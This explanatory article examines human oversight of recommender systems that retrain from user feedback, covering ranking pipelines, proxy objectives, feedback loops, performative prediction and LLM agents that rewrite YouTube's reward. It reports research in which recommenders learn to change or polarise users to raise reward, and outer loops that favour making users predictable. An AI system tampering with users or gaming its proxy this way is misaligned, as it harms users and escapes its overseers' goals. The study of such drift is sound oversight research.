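# Human oversight of recommender systems that update themselves from user feedback

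## What is a self-updating recommender, and what would it mean for people to oversee it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. Such systems fill YouTube's home page, Facebook and Instagram feeds, and music service queues. Many are self-updating, meaning they change their own models, settings or objectives based on user feedback, without a person approving each change. User feedback is anything people do or say in response to recommendations, from clicks, watch time and likes to reports and survey answers. This creates a feedback loop, because recommendations influence what people do, which then shapes later recommendations.

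Whether people can still steer such a system depends a good deal on which part of it changes, and how fast.

### The path of one recommendation

Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) is one of the fullest public descriptions of the route that a short video, such as one about mending a bicycle tyre, might take to a user's screen. It covers the Instagram page that shows people posts from accounts they do not follow. The description is three years old, but Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explainer last updated in June 2026, outlines much the same route for short videos.

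The first step is retrieval. There are billions of posts, too many to score one by one while the user waits, so several sources each pick out a few hundred candidates. These include trending posts, posts similar to ones the user has saved, and posts that a pair of neural networks matches to the user. One network represents the user as a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training brings a user's list close to a post's list when users like that one tend to engage with that sort of post.

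Ranking then happens in two stages. A light model scores thousands of candidates and keeps about a hundred. Engineers train it to predict which posts the next model would rank highest. The next model, which is heavier and more accurate, predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, like it or ask to see less of it. On Reels, it also predicts how long the user will watch. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), which describes an industrial recommender, stresses that the final ranker can never recover a candidate that an earlier ranker discarded.

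A formula then turns the predictions into one score. Cut down to three predictions, it reads:

V = a·C + b·L − c·S

V is the post's score. C, L and S are the predicted chances that the user will click on it, like it or ask for fewer such posts, and a, b and c are the weights of those three predictions. An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the ranking. With weights of 1, 4 and 10, a bicycle video with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 scores 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40, and a prank video with 0.50, 0.02 and 0.03 scores 0.28. Cutting the "see less" weight from 10 to 2 changes the scores to 0.48 and 0.52, which puts the prank video first even though the predictions about the user are the same. A recommender's objective is the quantity that training or weighting pushes the ranking model to maximise, and here the formula defines that quantity. According to *An End-to-End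 Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025), weighted formulas of this kind are common in industry, and engineers often set the weights by hand, using rules of thumb or prior knowledge.

In the last stage, Explore's engineers can set rules that remove or push down posts that look potentially harmful and forbid two posts in a row from the same author.

Some newer systems merge these stages. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model at the streaming service Yandex Music that, in its final live experiment, replaced the separate models for finding and ranking candidates. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) applies the final rules inside a model that builds the list item by item. A mandatory rule gives a forbidden candidate a score of minus infinity, while a softer rule only lowers the score, so a candidate that breaks it can still be chosen if its score is otherwise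 high enough. Merging the stages leaves engineers with fewer intermediate lists to inspect.

### From a response to an update

Suppose the user watches the bicycle video to the end and taps like. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system of that name at ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, learns from such actions without anyone having to intervene. One queue receives the user's actions, and another receives the features, which are the facts about the user and video that go into a prediction. A program matches the two by a key unique to each request, and each matched pair becomes a training example. A shopper may buy an item days after seeing it, so the program stores features on disk while they wait for a matching action. A training machine reads the example, adjusts the model so that its prediction would have been closer to what the user did, and passes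 the changed numbers to the machines that serve users.

The model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts (not the few weights in the value formula), change faster than any other part of a recommender. Monolith deployed new weights for individual users and items every few minutes, and for the shared network once a day, when traffic was lowest. Explore retrained hourly in 2023. Sona now delivers new weights every ten minutes. Other systems are slower. *TGR* (2026) gives weekly retraining as an example, and *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker in which engineers rarely update the language model but more often update the ranking model on top of it.

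Liu and colleagues tested how much more frequent updates improve a model's predictions. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. In a simulation on advertising data, AUC was about 79.4% for a model that did not continue learning, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. Moving from five hours to thirty minutes therefore added only 0.14 of a percentage point. The gain from continuous learning was far larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, at 14 to 18% on each of seven days. The simulation covered only two days of ad clicks, so it can't establish how much a few hours' pause for checking would harm a video feed, but it gives no reason to think the harm must be disastrous.

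Settings change over days or weeks. Explore had hundreds of them, including the weights in the value formula and the number of posts to fetch from each source. Meta described an optimiser that tunes them on live users. Engineers name the settings it may change, a metric to raise and limits on how far other metrics may fall, and leave the rest to the program. Tuning sometimes took more than a month. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tuning four settings of the reward in two weeks at YouTube, where large language models now do part of this engineering.

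Changes to the objective follow no fixed schedule, and they redefine what counts as a good recommendation. Wang and colleagues describe the relation between the levels as two nested problems. In the lower problem, training searches for the weights that best fit a proxy reward, given a configuration Φ. A proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal that nobody can measure directly, such as watch time for satisfaction. In the upper problem, engineers search for the Φ whose trained model does best on the measures the company ultimately cares about (M). Φ includes the definition of the reward itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better proxy score doesn't guarantee a better M, since a model may improve on a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied. People at the company have to choose M, because neither search determines it.

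Settings and objective are less distinct in practice than in the notation. Lowering the "see less" weight from 10 to 2, for example, changes the feed's objective, even though it looks like tuning.

### What there is to oversee

YouTube says that its system learns from over 80 billion signals a day. No staff could review recommendations at that scale, and a reviewer would seldom learn much from a single one. A video about dieting, for example, may be harmless on its own but harmful as one of four hundred in a row. People can therefore oversee a recommender only by overseeing its updates and their aggregate effects.

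Even the updates are too many for people to read. A model that receives new weights every ten minutes is updated 144 times a day, and Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram had more than 1,000 models in 2025 and was launching more than ten new ones a week. People could examine ten launches a week, but for the weight updates they have to rely on measures of what the new weights do.

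*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. Its definition of a "human in the loop" broadly includes anyone who gives feedback or labels data. By this definition, every user who taps "like" is in the loop, so we can infer little about human control from the phrase.

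A narrower usage is more helpful for recommenders. A person is in the loop if an update waits for their approval. They are on the loop if the update takes effect by itself while they watch and can halt or reverse it. They are over the loop if they set the goals and limits, review the results from time to time and decide whether the system should run at all. Nobody can realistically approve new weights every ten minutes, so people can be at most on the loop for those updates, but a new objective can wait for approval. Laws such as the EU's AI Act add their own requirements.

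None of these positions guarantees effective oversight. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a person's involvement may be ineffective when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

### Tracking, tracing and a four-part test

Philosophers faced this problem earlier, in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase they take from Horowitz and Scharre, controls nothing important. They also argue that control doesn't require a person to be close to the action in space and time. They instead propose two necessary conditions for control.

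The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. This means that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system's behaviour would have changed to match. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Someone then noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it was giving the right answers by tracking the wrong property. A recommender that maximises watch time can do the same. Its feed looks right as long as people watch longest what they are glad to have watched. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on what it would show them if the videos they watched longest were not the ones they were glad to have watched.

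Reasons also differ in how close they are to the act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between near reasons, such as the intention to send this draft, and more distant ones. It observes that a system can track the near reasons perfectly while failing to track the distant ones. A feed would fit that description if it adapted to each tap within minutes but never to the user's wish to spend fewer evenings on it.

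Tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think that responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition in that case, because no one person has both kinds of understanding. The same could happen at a platform where modellers know what watch time fails to measure, while managers accept responsibility for the feed but assume that watch time measures satisfaction.

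The account does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of designers, operators or legislators, and a system can pursue a bad goal while under meaningful human control. A feed that reliably maximises advertising revenue because its owners want that may qualify. Showing that people control a recommender therefore does not establish that it serves its users.

The conditions are also abstract. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* complains that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for practice. For a self-updating recommender they come down to a test with four parts:

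1. People set the goal.
2. People can see when the system's behaviour departs from it.
3. People can correct the departure in time, before the harm grows large or hard to undo.
4. They do so by an informed decision and not by routine approval.

The goal and the correction come from tracking, since a system that nobody can redirect does not respond to anyone's reasons for long. The requirement that someone sees and understands comes from tracing. The "in time" requirement may be the hardest to meet. Wang and colleagues say that real evidence of user satisfaction takes days or weeks to arrive. If it took two weeks, a model on Sona's schedule would receive about 2,000 new sets of weights before the evidence arrived.

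People who must routinely approve requests stop paying attention to what they approve, a failure that Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Their evidence comes from users of AI agents, whose task differs from that of an engineer who signs off a model launch. Still, a signature on each launch would not by itself meet the fourth part of the test.

### What counts as drift

The system drifts when its behaviour gradually moves away from the goal people set, without anyone deciding to change that goal. Drift has two sources, which need different remedies.

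One reason to update a recommender is that patterns in user data change, because a person's interest can move to another topic within minutes. Engineers call this concept drift, and Liu and colleagues built Monolith to deal with it. A model frozen in December would go on recommending Christmas recipes in January. Its goal would be the same, but its behaviour would no longer serve that goal. The natural remedy is to retrain the model often on fresh data.

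The other source is the system's own influence. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, model the recommender, its users and content creators as a single system in which each affects the others. A user's next state, x(t+1), depends on their present state, x(t), and on what the recommender has just shown them, y(t). The user's actions then feed the recommender's next update, while creators move towards formats that draw engagement. Someone who watched the bicycle video is shown more like it and watches a few, partly because they are on the screen, and the log records a growing interest in bicycles. The log contains no reactions to videos the person never saw. Retraining on fresh data doesn't fix this, because the data carries the system's influence into the next model, and faster retraining only makes that happen sooner.

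A rise in cycling views might come from the spring weather or from the feed, and the log can look the same either way. To find out which caused it, a company needs a comparison group of users who did not receive the updates.

A deliberate change of goal is not drift, even if it greatly alters what people see. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes such a change. Meta's staff asked users how well a video matched their interests and found that the existing rules for inferring interest were right in only 48.3% of the cases they flagged. The staff trained a model on the survey answers and added its output to the value formula. In tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. People chose the new objective for a stated reason and with evidence, and any later drift has to be measured against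 that objective.

An optimiser that adjusts the formula's weights by itself is a harder case, because someone chose its metric but nobody chose the resulting trade-off. Even though every step followed instructions, the change is drift if the result no longer serves the goal people had in mind, but not if it still does.

Outsiders, including users who notice a different feed, can rarely tell whether the system learned the change or someone at the company decided on it. Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking* gives both causes in one sentence: the models and their inputs change as the system learns and as the company modifies its products.

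## How can learning from user feedback move a system away from its goals?

A recommender can drift from its goals even when its code works as intended and every update improves the metric its engineers chose. Researchers have described four ways this can happen. The objective may leave out something people care about. The system may train on data that its own choices produced. Its predictions may change the people they are about. And a system trained to maximize long-run reward may increase that reward by changing its users. All four can occur in one feed, but they rest on different assumptions, so a remedy for one may not address another.

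### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formally analyses what happens when a machine optimises an incomplete objective. People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each of them. The machine's proxy depends on only J of these attributes, with J < L. A constraint limits which states are possible, and at that limit more of one attribute means less of another. The machine raises the proxy step by step, as far as the constraint allows.

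Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four values. Because users have finite attention, the squares of the values cannot total more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity takes a lot of resources to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

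The table follows one such feed. The starting values are invented, and so is the rule that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first but then falls below its starting level, and someone watching only the proxy could not tell when utility began to fall.

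The machine drives every attribute outside the proxy to its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, giving up a little of it would allow a little more revenue, which would raise the proxy, so the machine would not have finished optimizing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that utility falls below any given level if the minimum for a neglected attribute is low enough. This result requires a further condition, which roughly rules out worlds where an unlimited gain in one attribute makes up for an unlimited loss in another.

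How much this matters for a real feed depends on how bad the neglected attributes can get and how close the feed is to the limit, neither of which the theorem specifies. If the attributes cannot fall below zero, the feed in the table ends only 1.9 points below its start. A poorly optimised recommender may have room to improve on all four attributes at once, in which case raising the proxy does no harm. The result describes strong optimisation, so a metric may work well for a company for a long time and become harmful only later.

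In the same model, utility can keep rising if people regularly replace the proxy based on the current state, even under pessimistic assumptions about how the machine behaves. But to choose the next proxy, they have to see the neglected attributes, which designers left out because they were hard to measure.

### Training on data the system selected

A feed can also run away when the measure is sound and the user never changes. Suppose a user clicks on videos of type A 55% of the time and on type B 50% of the time. The feed begins with equal amounts of each. At every update, the system sets each type's share of the feed to its share of the clicks in the last round. If p(t) is A's share after t updates, then

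p(t+1) = 0.55·p(t) / [0.55·p(t) + 0.50·(1 − p(t))]

Dividing this by the matching expression for B shows that the odds for A (A's share divided by B's share) grow by a factor of 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 per update. After one update, A has 52.4% of the feed. After ten, the odds are 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 and A has about 72%. After 24, the odds are 9.85 and A has about 91%.

The user still likes B nearly as much as A. The company also gains little, since the overall click rate rises from 52.5% to 54.5%. On a chart of clicks, this rise would look like a modest, steady improvement.

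The feedback loop advances with each update. Twenty-four updates take two years if the system retrains monthly but only one day if it retrains hourly, so faster updating leaves people less time to notice a problem. However, a person who watches ten videos of each type in an hour will average only half a click more on A than on B, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. A one-day runaway is therefore plausible only if the system pools clicks from many users.

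The runaway depends on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them stops it. One is that the rule counts clicks but ignores how often the system showed each type. Dividing clicks by showings corrects for this and recovers the true rates of 55% and 50%. If the system then divides the feed in proportion to those rates, A gets 52.4% and stays there. According to *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), without such a correction a recommender's sampling bias can lead to feedback loops and to estimates that don't approach the truth as data accumulates. But the correction fixes only the estimates, and a system that always shows the type with the higher estimated click rate would fill the feed with A even if its estimates were perfect.

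The rule also sets aside none of the feed for experiments. If the system instead fills a fifth of the feed with videos picked at random, half of them A and half B, A's share settles at about 59%. With a tenth, it settles at about 68%.

Finally, the example assumes that the user never tires of A. Suppose A's click rate falls by one percentage point for every five points that its share rises above half. Once A has 75% of the feed, the user clicks on both types equally often and A's share stops growing. This saturation is a negative feedback loop, which is also how *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes boredom. Feedback loops are therefore not inherently harmful. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort them by which part of the process a system's decision affects, such as who keeps using the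 system, what those people want or what the system records about them. They find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

### When tastes follow the feed

Watching A may also make the user like A more. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this effect from the narrowing of the feed. It uses "echo chamber" for a user's interest growing or shrinking through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for the system showing only a limited selection. The worked example above had a filter bubble but no echo chamber, because the user's interests stayed the same.

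Let μ(t) be the user's interest in each item at step t. Jiang and colleagues call it weakly degenerate if, with probability one, its distance from the starting point, ‖μ(t) − μ(0)‖, exceeds every bound at some time. It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given bound. For an item that the system keeps showing forever, they prove weak degeneracy under the very mild assumption that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Their proof of strong degeneracy also requires that each step have a maximum size and that, once interest is far from the middle, the average step move it further away by at least a fixed amount.

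The weak result implies little about how far a user's feed will drift in the next year. Even a random walk with no outward pull satisfies its condition, because such a walk strays arbitrarily far if it continues forever.

A simpler version makes clear what the strong result depends on:

μ(t+1) = (1 + k)·μ(t) + b

Reinforcement corresponds to a positive k, which makes any distance from the balance point grow by a factor of 1 + k with each showing. Boredom corresponds to a negative k, and interest settles at the balance point if k is between −2 and 0. Whether people get hooked or bored depends on them and the material, and can't be worked out from the mathematics alone.

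Jiang and colleagues also asked what a recommender's design contributes when k has the bad sign. They simulated a user and a pool of 100 items over 5,000 steps, with five items shown at a time. Each click or failure to click moved the user's interest by at most 0.01. They compared five ways of choosing items, and with all but random choice, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Recommenders given the user's exact interests pushed them to extremes faster than ones that had to learn them by trial and error, so better prediction, which engineers normally count as progress, made the problem worse.

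Exploration had a less simple effect than in the example with A and B. Adding a little random noise to the choices of a recommender with perfect knowledge sped up the drift in interests, because the noise led the recommender to items that reinforced interest even more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items combined with continued exploration helped most. A method that always tries unseen items first almost stopped the drift when the pool of items grew with the square root of time. Thompson sampling, which explores new items less, needed the pool to grow faster, in proportion to time. The recommenders with perfect knowledge drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

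In this model, a reaction to one item gives no information about similar items, unlike in any modern recommender. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, makes that criticism and proposes a more realistic model. Its model represents the user by a short list of numbers, u, and each item by another, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score s, and the predicted chance that the user likes the item is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The system picks items at random with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high it nearly always picks from the highest-scoring items. After each response, it adjusts u.

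The crucial assumption concerns the user, whose reactions are always somewhat stronger than the model predicts. The true chance of a like differs from the predicted chance by

γ · α · 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is swayed, and α is a scaling factor that keeps the result a valid probability. If γ is 0.5 and the model predicts a 60% chance, the true chance is 76%. The model raises its estimate, the user's reaction exceeds it again, and the cycle repeats. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every direction the model can represent, the only resting point is a user with no preferences. From any other start, each expected update makes u longer.

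The conclusion nearly follows from the assumption alone, because if a user's reactions always exceed the prediction, no prediction can be final. The proof also doesn't establish how fast scores diverge. The extra reaction fades as scores become extreme, and the paper lists the rate of divergence among its open questions. The proof therefore shows which way scores move for users who react this way, but not how many people do.

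In simulations with 100,000 items, Kalimeris and colleagues labelled between 0.1% and 1% of the items "problematic" and started with users who had some affinity for them. However rare these items were, the system became increasingly likely to recommend them, because ordinary items that resembled them led the system towards them. Removing nine-tenths of the problematic items therefore did not stop the drift towards the rest. Making smaller adjustments to u at each update did reduce the drift. Facebook tried another remedy in a live test, ranking borderline videos lower.

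*Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) uses the term "self-induced concept drift" for changes in users' interests that the system itself causes. The paper extends the analysis by Jiang and colleagues to users whose interests also shift at random.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that influence their own data. Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arises while that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

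PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining does something different. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best model for that data:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no model has lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to a feed. Suppose some users are cycling fans and the rest are not. The model predicts that a fan clicks on a cycling video with probability ½ + θ, while the true probability is ½ + μ + εθ. Here μ is fans' existing taste for cycling videos, and ε is how strongly the prediction changes their behavior, perhaps because it leads the system to show them more cycling. For everyone else, each plus sign becomes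 a minus sign. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

When a model starts at θ = 0, fans click 70% of the time, and retraining sets θ to 0.2. Fans then click 74% of the time, so the next retraining sets θ to 0.24. The one after that sets it to 0.248, and θ converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. There the model predicts that fans will click 75% of the time, and they do, so further retraining changes nothing. A team that compared predictions with outcomes would find the model perfectly accurate, although the model's own influence raised the click rate from 70% to 75%.

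The optimal model is at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It predicts that fans will click 83% of the time, but they click 77% of the time. Although its forecasts are exaggerated, its average squared error is 0.183, lower than the stable model's 0.188, because the exaggeration pushes people further towards the extremes, which makes them easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and the formula doesn't account for whether fans are glad to be watching more cycling.

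Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions, retraining converges to a stable point near the optimal one. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no flat stretches, and small changes to the model must cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point has the highest possible performative risk. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), confirms that in general a stable point need not be optimal, nor an optimal point stable. So the fact that a model has stopped changing between updates is no evidence that it performs well.

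The convergence theorem may not fit recommenders well. It assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, which is false if users' habits still reflect earlier recommendations. Kalimeris and colleagues add that many real systems, including those based on matrix factorisation like their own, do not meet the theory's requirements.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training would begin to favour changing users, rather than changing them only as a side effect. A recommender judged by its accuracy can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might do the latter by altering what they like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. In the paper, an incentive is "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and that incentive is "hidden" if the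 learning method would not teach the system the behaviour. A method that uses only the immediate response to each recommendation usually hides the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later.

Adding an outer loop to training can reveal an incentive to make users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to make its users more predictable will score better by the next comparison, so the outer loop will copy it.

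One experiment used a simple game that a learner plays against its own past behaviour. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one extra point in the next round. Learners trained only on the immediate reward should never cooperate, and without an outer loop they almost never did. With an outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated, although the reward was the same in both cases.

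In a toy news recommender, the outer loop raised accuracy faster and also changed users' interests sooner and by more. The difference appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so a learner had to be fairly accurate to benefit from changing users. Some change was certain because the simulation always raised users' interest in a topic when the system put that topic first, but the outer loop added to it. The proposed remedy, rotating learners among separate groups of users so that none benefits from its own influence, worked in the game but failed in the news recommender.

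The optimiser that tunes Instagram Explore's settings and the language models that do engineering work at YouTube also act as outer loops, because they select configurations by their results on live users. These loops are weaker than population-based training, which copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so the experiment doesn't show that they have the same effect. It does show that a system's behaviour can change completely while its metric stays the same. Reviewers who examine only changes to the objective would miss this.

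### Systems that plan ahead

Reinforcement learning explicitly trains a system to maximise the sum of present and future rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Such a system can gain by showing users something they don't want. Take a user who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, so a system that optimises only for the next click wouldn't do it. But suppose the right-wing article also irritates the user enough to raise their click rate on left-wing articles by two percentage points (an invented number). Leaving the discount aside, the system recovers its loss after fifteen more left-wing articles and gains from every one after that.

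Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe the general case with a causal diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded response and then to the reward, as designers intend. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden opinions, to later responses, and then to the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can increase its reward through this second path. Designers can't block the path by hiding responses from the system, because it would then have nothing to learn from.

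Learnable tampering need not occur. The paper defines a system as "exploiting" learnable tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The definition is clear but hard to apply outside a simulation, since no platform can train its system in such a world.

Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a small simulation in which a system recommended 30 articles in a row to one of five simulated users. Each article came from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Articles from the opposing side gradually raised a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This effect is a simplified version of one found in research where exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. They used a basic form of Q-learning, a standard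 reinforcement learning method, because that form provably converges to the best strategy.

The system learned the same plan for all four users who leaned left or right. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring which side the user was on. In the second quarter it showed mainly articles from the opposite side, even though the user rarely clicked on them, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not use this plan on the centrist, because doing so would have gained it nothing. The system also used the plan on users who had not been part of the training.

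Tampering added little to the total reward. A crude rule that picked sources at random for the first third of the session, and then stayed with the most successful one, earned a similar amount. A company in this position would therefore lose little by forbidding tampering. Yet the learning algorithm learned to tamper every time it was retrained, so it could not be relied on to find the harmless strategy by itself.

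The researchers describe their environment as highly abstracted, and they built the opportunity to polarise users into it. A shorter horizon would not remove the whole problem. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that systems with short horizons can also cause systematic and unwanted changes in preferences, and proposes penalising such changes directly.

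### What happens over two years of retraining

Two recent simulations combine several of these elements, starting from real purchase and listening histories. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), simulated Amazon customers sometimes chose from a recommended list and sometimes on their own, and the recommender periodically retrained on their choices. Individual customers spread their purchases more evenly, but purchases overall became concentrated on fewer products.

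These findings can both be true, even though they sound contradictory. In a small example, ten shoppers each buy ten items, nine of their own favourite product and one of a shared bestseller. Each shopper has a different favourite, so every basket is lopsided, but the shop's sales are spread almost evenly over eleven products. A recommender then leads each shopper to buy five of their favourite and five of the bestseller. Every basket is now evenly split, but the bestseller makes up half of all sales. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete evenness and values near 1 mean extreme concentration, each basket falls from 0.40 to 0 while the shop as a whole rises from 0.01 to 0.41.

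The same group's later study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), shows that the good half of this result depends on what one compares. It covers Amazon purchases and music listening on Last.fm, with eight recommendation algorithms that retrained monthly for 24 simulated months. The adoption rate, which is the chance that a user picks from the recommendations, ranged from 0 to 1. At the end, users with higher adoption rates generally had more even consumption, slightly so on Amazon and markedly so on Last.fm. But at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell month after month, with every algorithm and on both datasets.

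A company that compared heavy and light users of its recommender system on one day could conclude that the system broadens people's choices, but if it followed the same people for two years, it could conclude that the system narrows them.

The recommender is probably not the only cause of that narrowing, since it happened at every adoption rate. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had often bought before and another 40% were things popular with everyone. Such habits may narrow consumption even without a recommender. The measure also covers only how evenly users spread their consumption over items they have already tried, so someone who plays two artists fifty times each gets a perfect score. For one algorithm, SpectralCF, the apparent gain in diversity on Last.fm came from users dividing their attention differently among familiar artists, not from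 discovery, according to the paper.

Collective effects varied widely with the algorithm and the market. With SpectralCF on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 if nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 if everybody did. On Last.fm the differences were mild. With three of the eight algorithms, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption, whereas the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. On both datasets, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to be levelling off, unlike the endless growth in the models by Jiang and Kalimeris.

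These simulations show that drift is possible under stated assumptions, but not how often it happens. Their results depend largely on how simulated users are assumed to respond, as the contrast between boredom and reinforcement shows. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) describes a case where such assumptions matter. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. Real people can scroll past a recommendation or close the app, and records of their behavior suggest that they mostly reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites.

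## Which decisions have people handed over to the system?

Engineers made the main choices behind the feedback loops in the last section, such as the reward, the value formula and the updating schedule. In 2026 several companies described systems that also make many of those choices. These systems use LLM agents, which are large language models that plan and carry out tasks with tools, to do the work of a recommendation engineer.

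### Six decisions in a conventional change

Suppose an engineer suspects that a feed shows too many near-identical cycling videos. Getting from that suspicion to a different feed takes six decisions:

1. **Idea.** The engineer picks a problem and a remedy, perhaps a penalty on videos that resemble the last one watched.
2. **Code.** The engineer decides how to build the penalty into the ranking system.
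3. **Offline test.** The engineer trains the changed model, scores it on stored data and decides whether it is good enough to try on people.
4. **Live test.** An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Somebody decides how many users take part and for how long.
5. **Launch.** Somebody decides whether everyone gets the change.
6. **Later review.** Months afterwards, somebody checks whether the change still does what it was meant to do.

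*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the path from idea to launch at DASHEN, a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. People decide whether to launch a change at a meeting called Launch Review, where they consider the offline evidence, live effects, code readiness and guardrail metrics (measures that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit). A person can stop or alter a change at any of six points along the path, so automating any of them removes a chance to intervene.

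### YouTube's agents rewrite the reward

In symbols, the two nested problems that Wang and colleagues describe are:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

Engineers used to search for the best configuration themselves, but YouTube now has two agents do it. As before, Φ is the configuration and M is the set of measures the company ultimately cares about. θ stands for the model's weights, D for the logs of user behaviour, L for the model's error on the proxy reward, G for costs such as training, and C for the cap on those costs.

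The offline agent wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on stored data. The online agent ranks the candidates, gives live traffic to the best few and ends experiments that look unpromising. Both agents run daily and read a shared journal of earlier configurations and their results.

One version of the offline agent specialises in the reward. It searches user logs for patterns, such as people watching shared videos for longer, and edits the code that turns user behaviour into training labels. The training loss can't show whether a new reward is better, because clicks alone are easier to predict than a mixture of clicks and satisfaction, so a clicks-only reward gives a lower loss whatever its merits. The agent instead judges each new reward, itself a proxy for satisfaction, by a second proxy, such as how closely the model's predictions match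 actual long watches.

The new reward multiplies the old formula by a factor that depends on whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. Wang and colleagues say the agent can redefine "the business logic of success".

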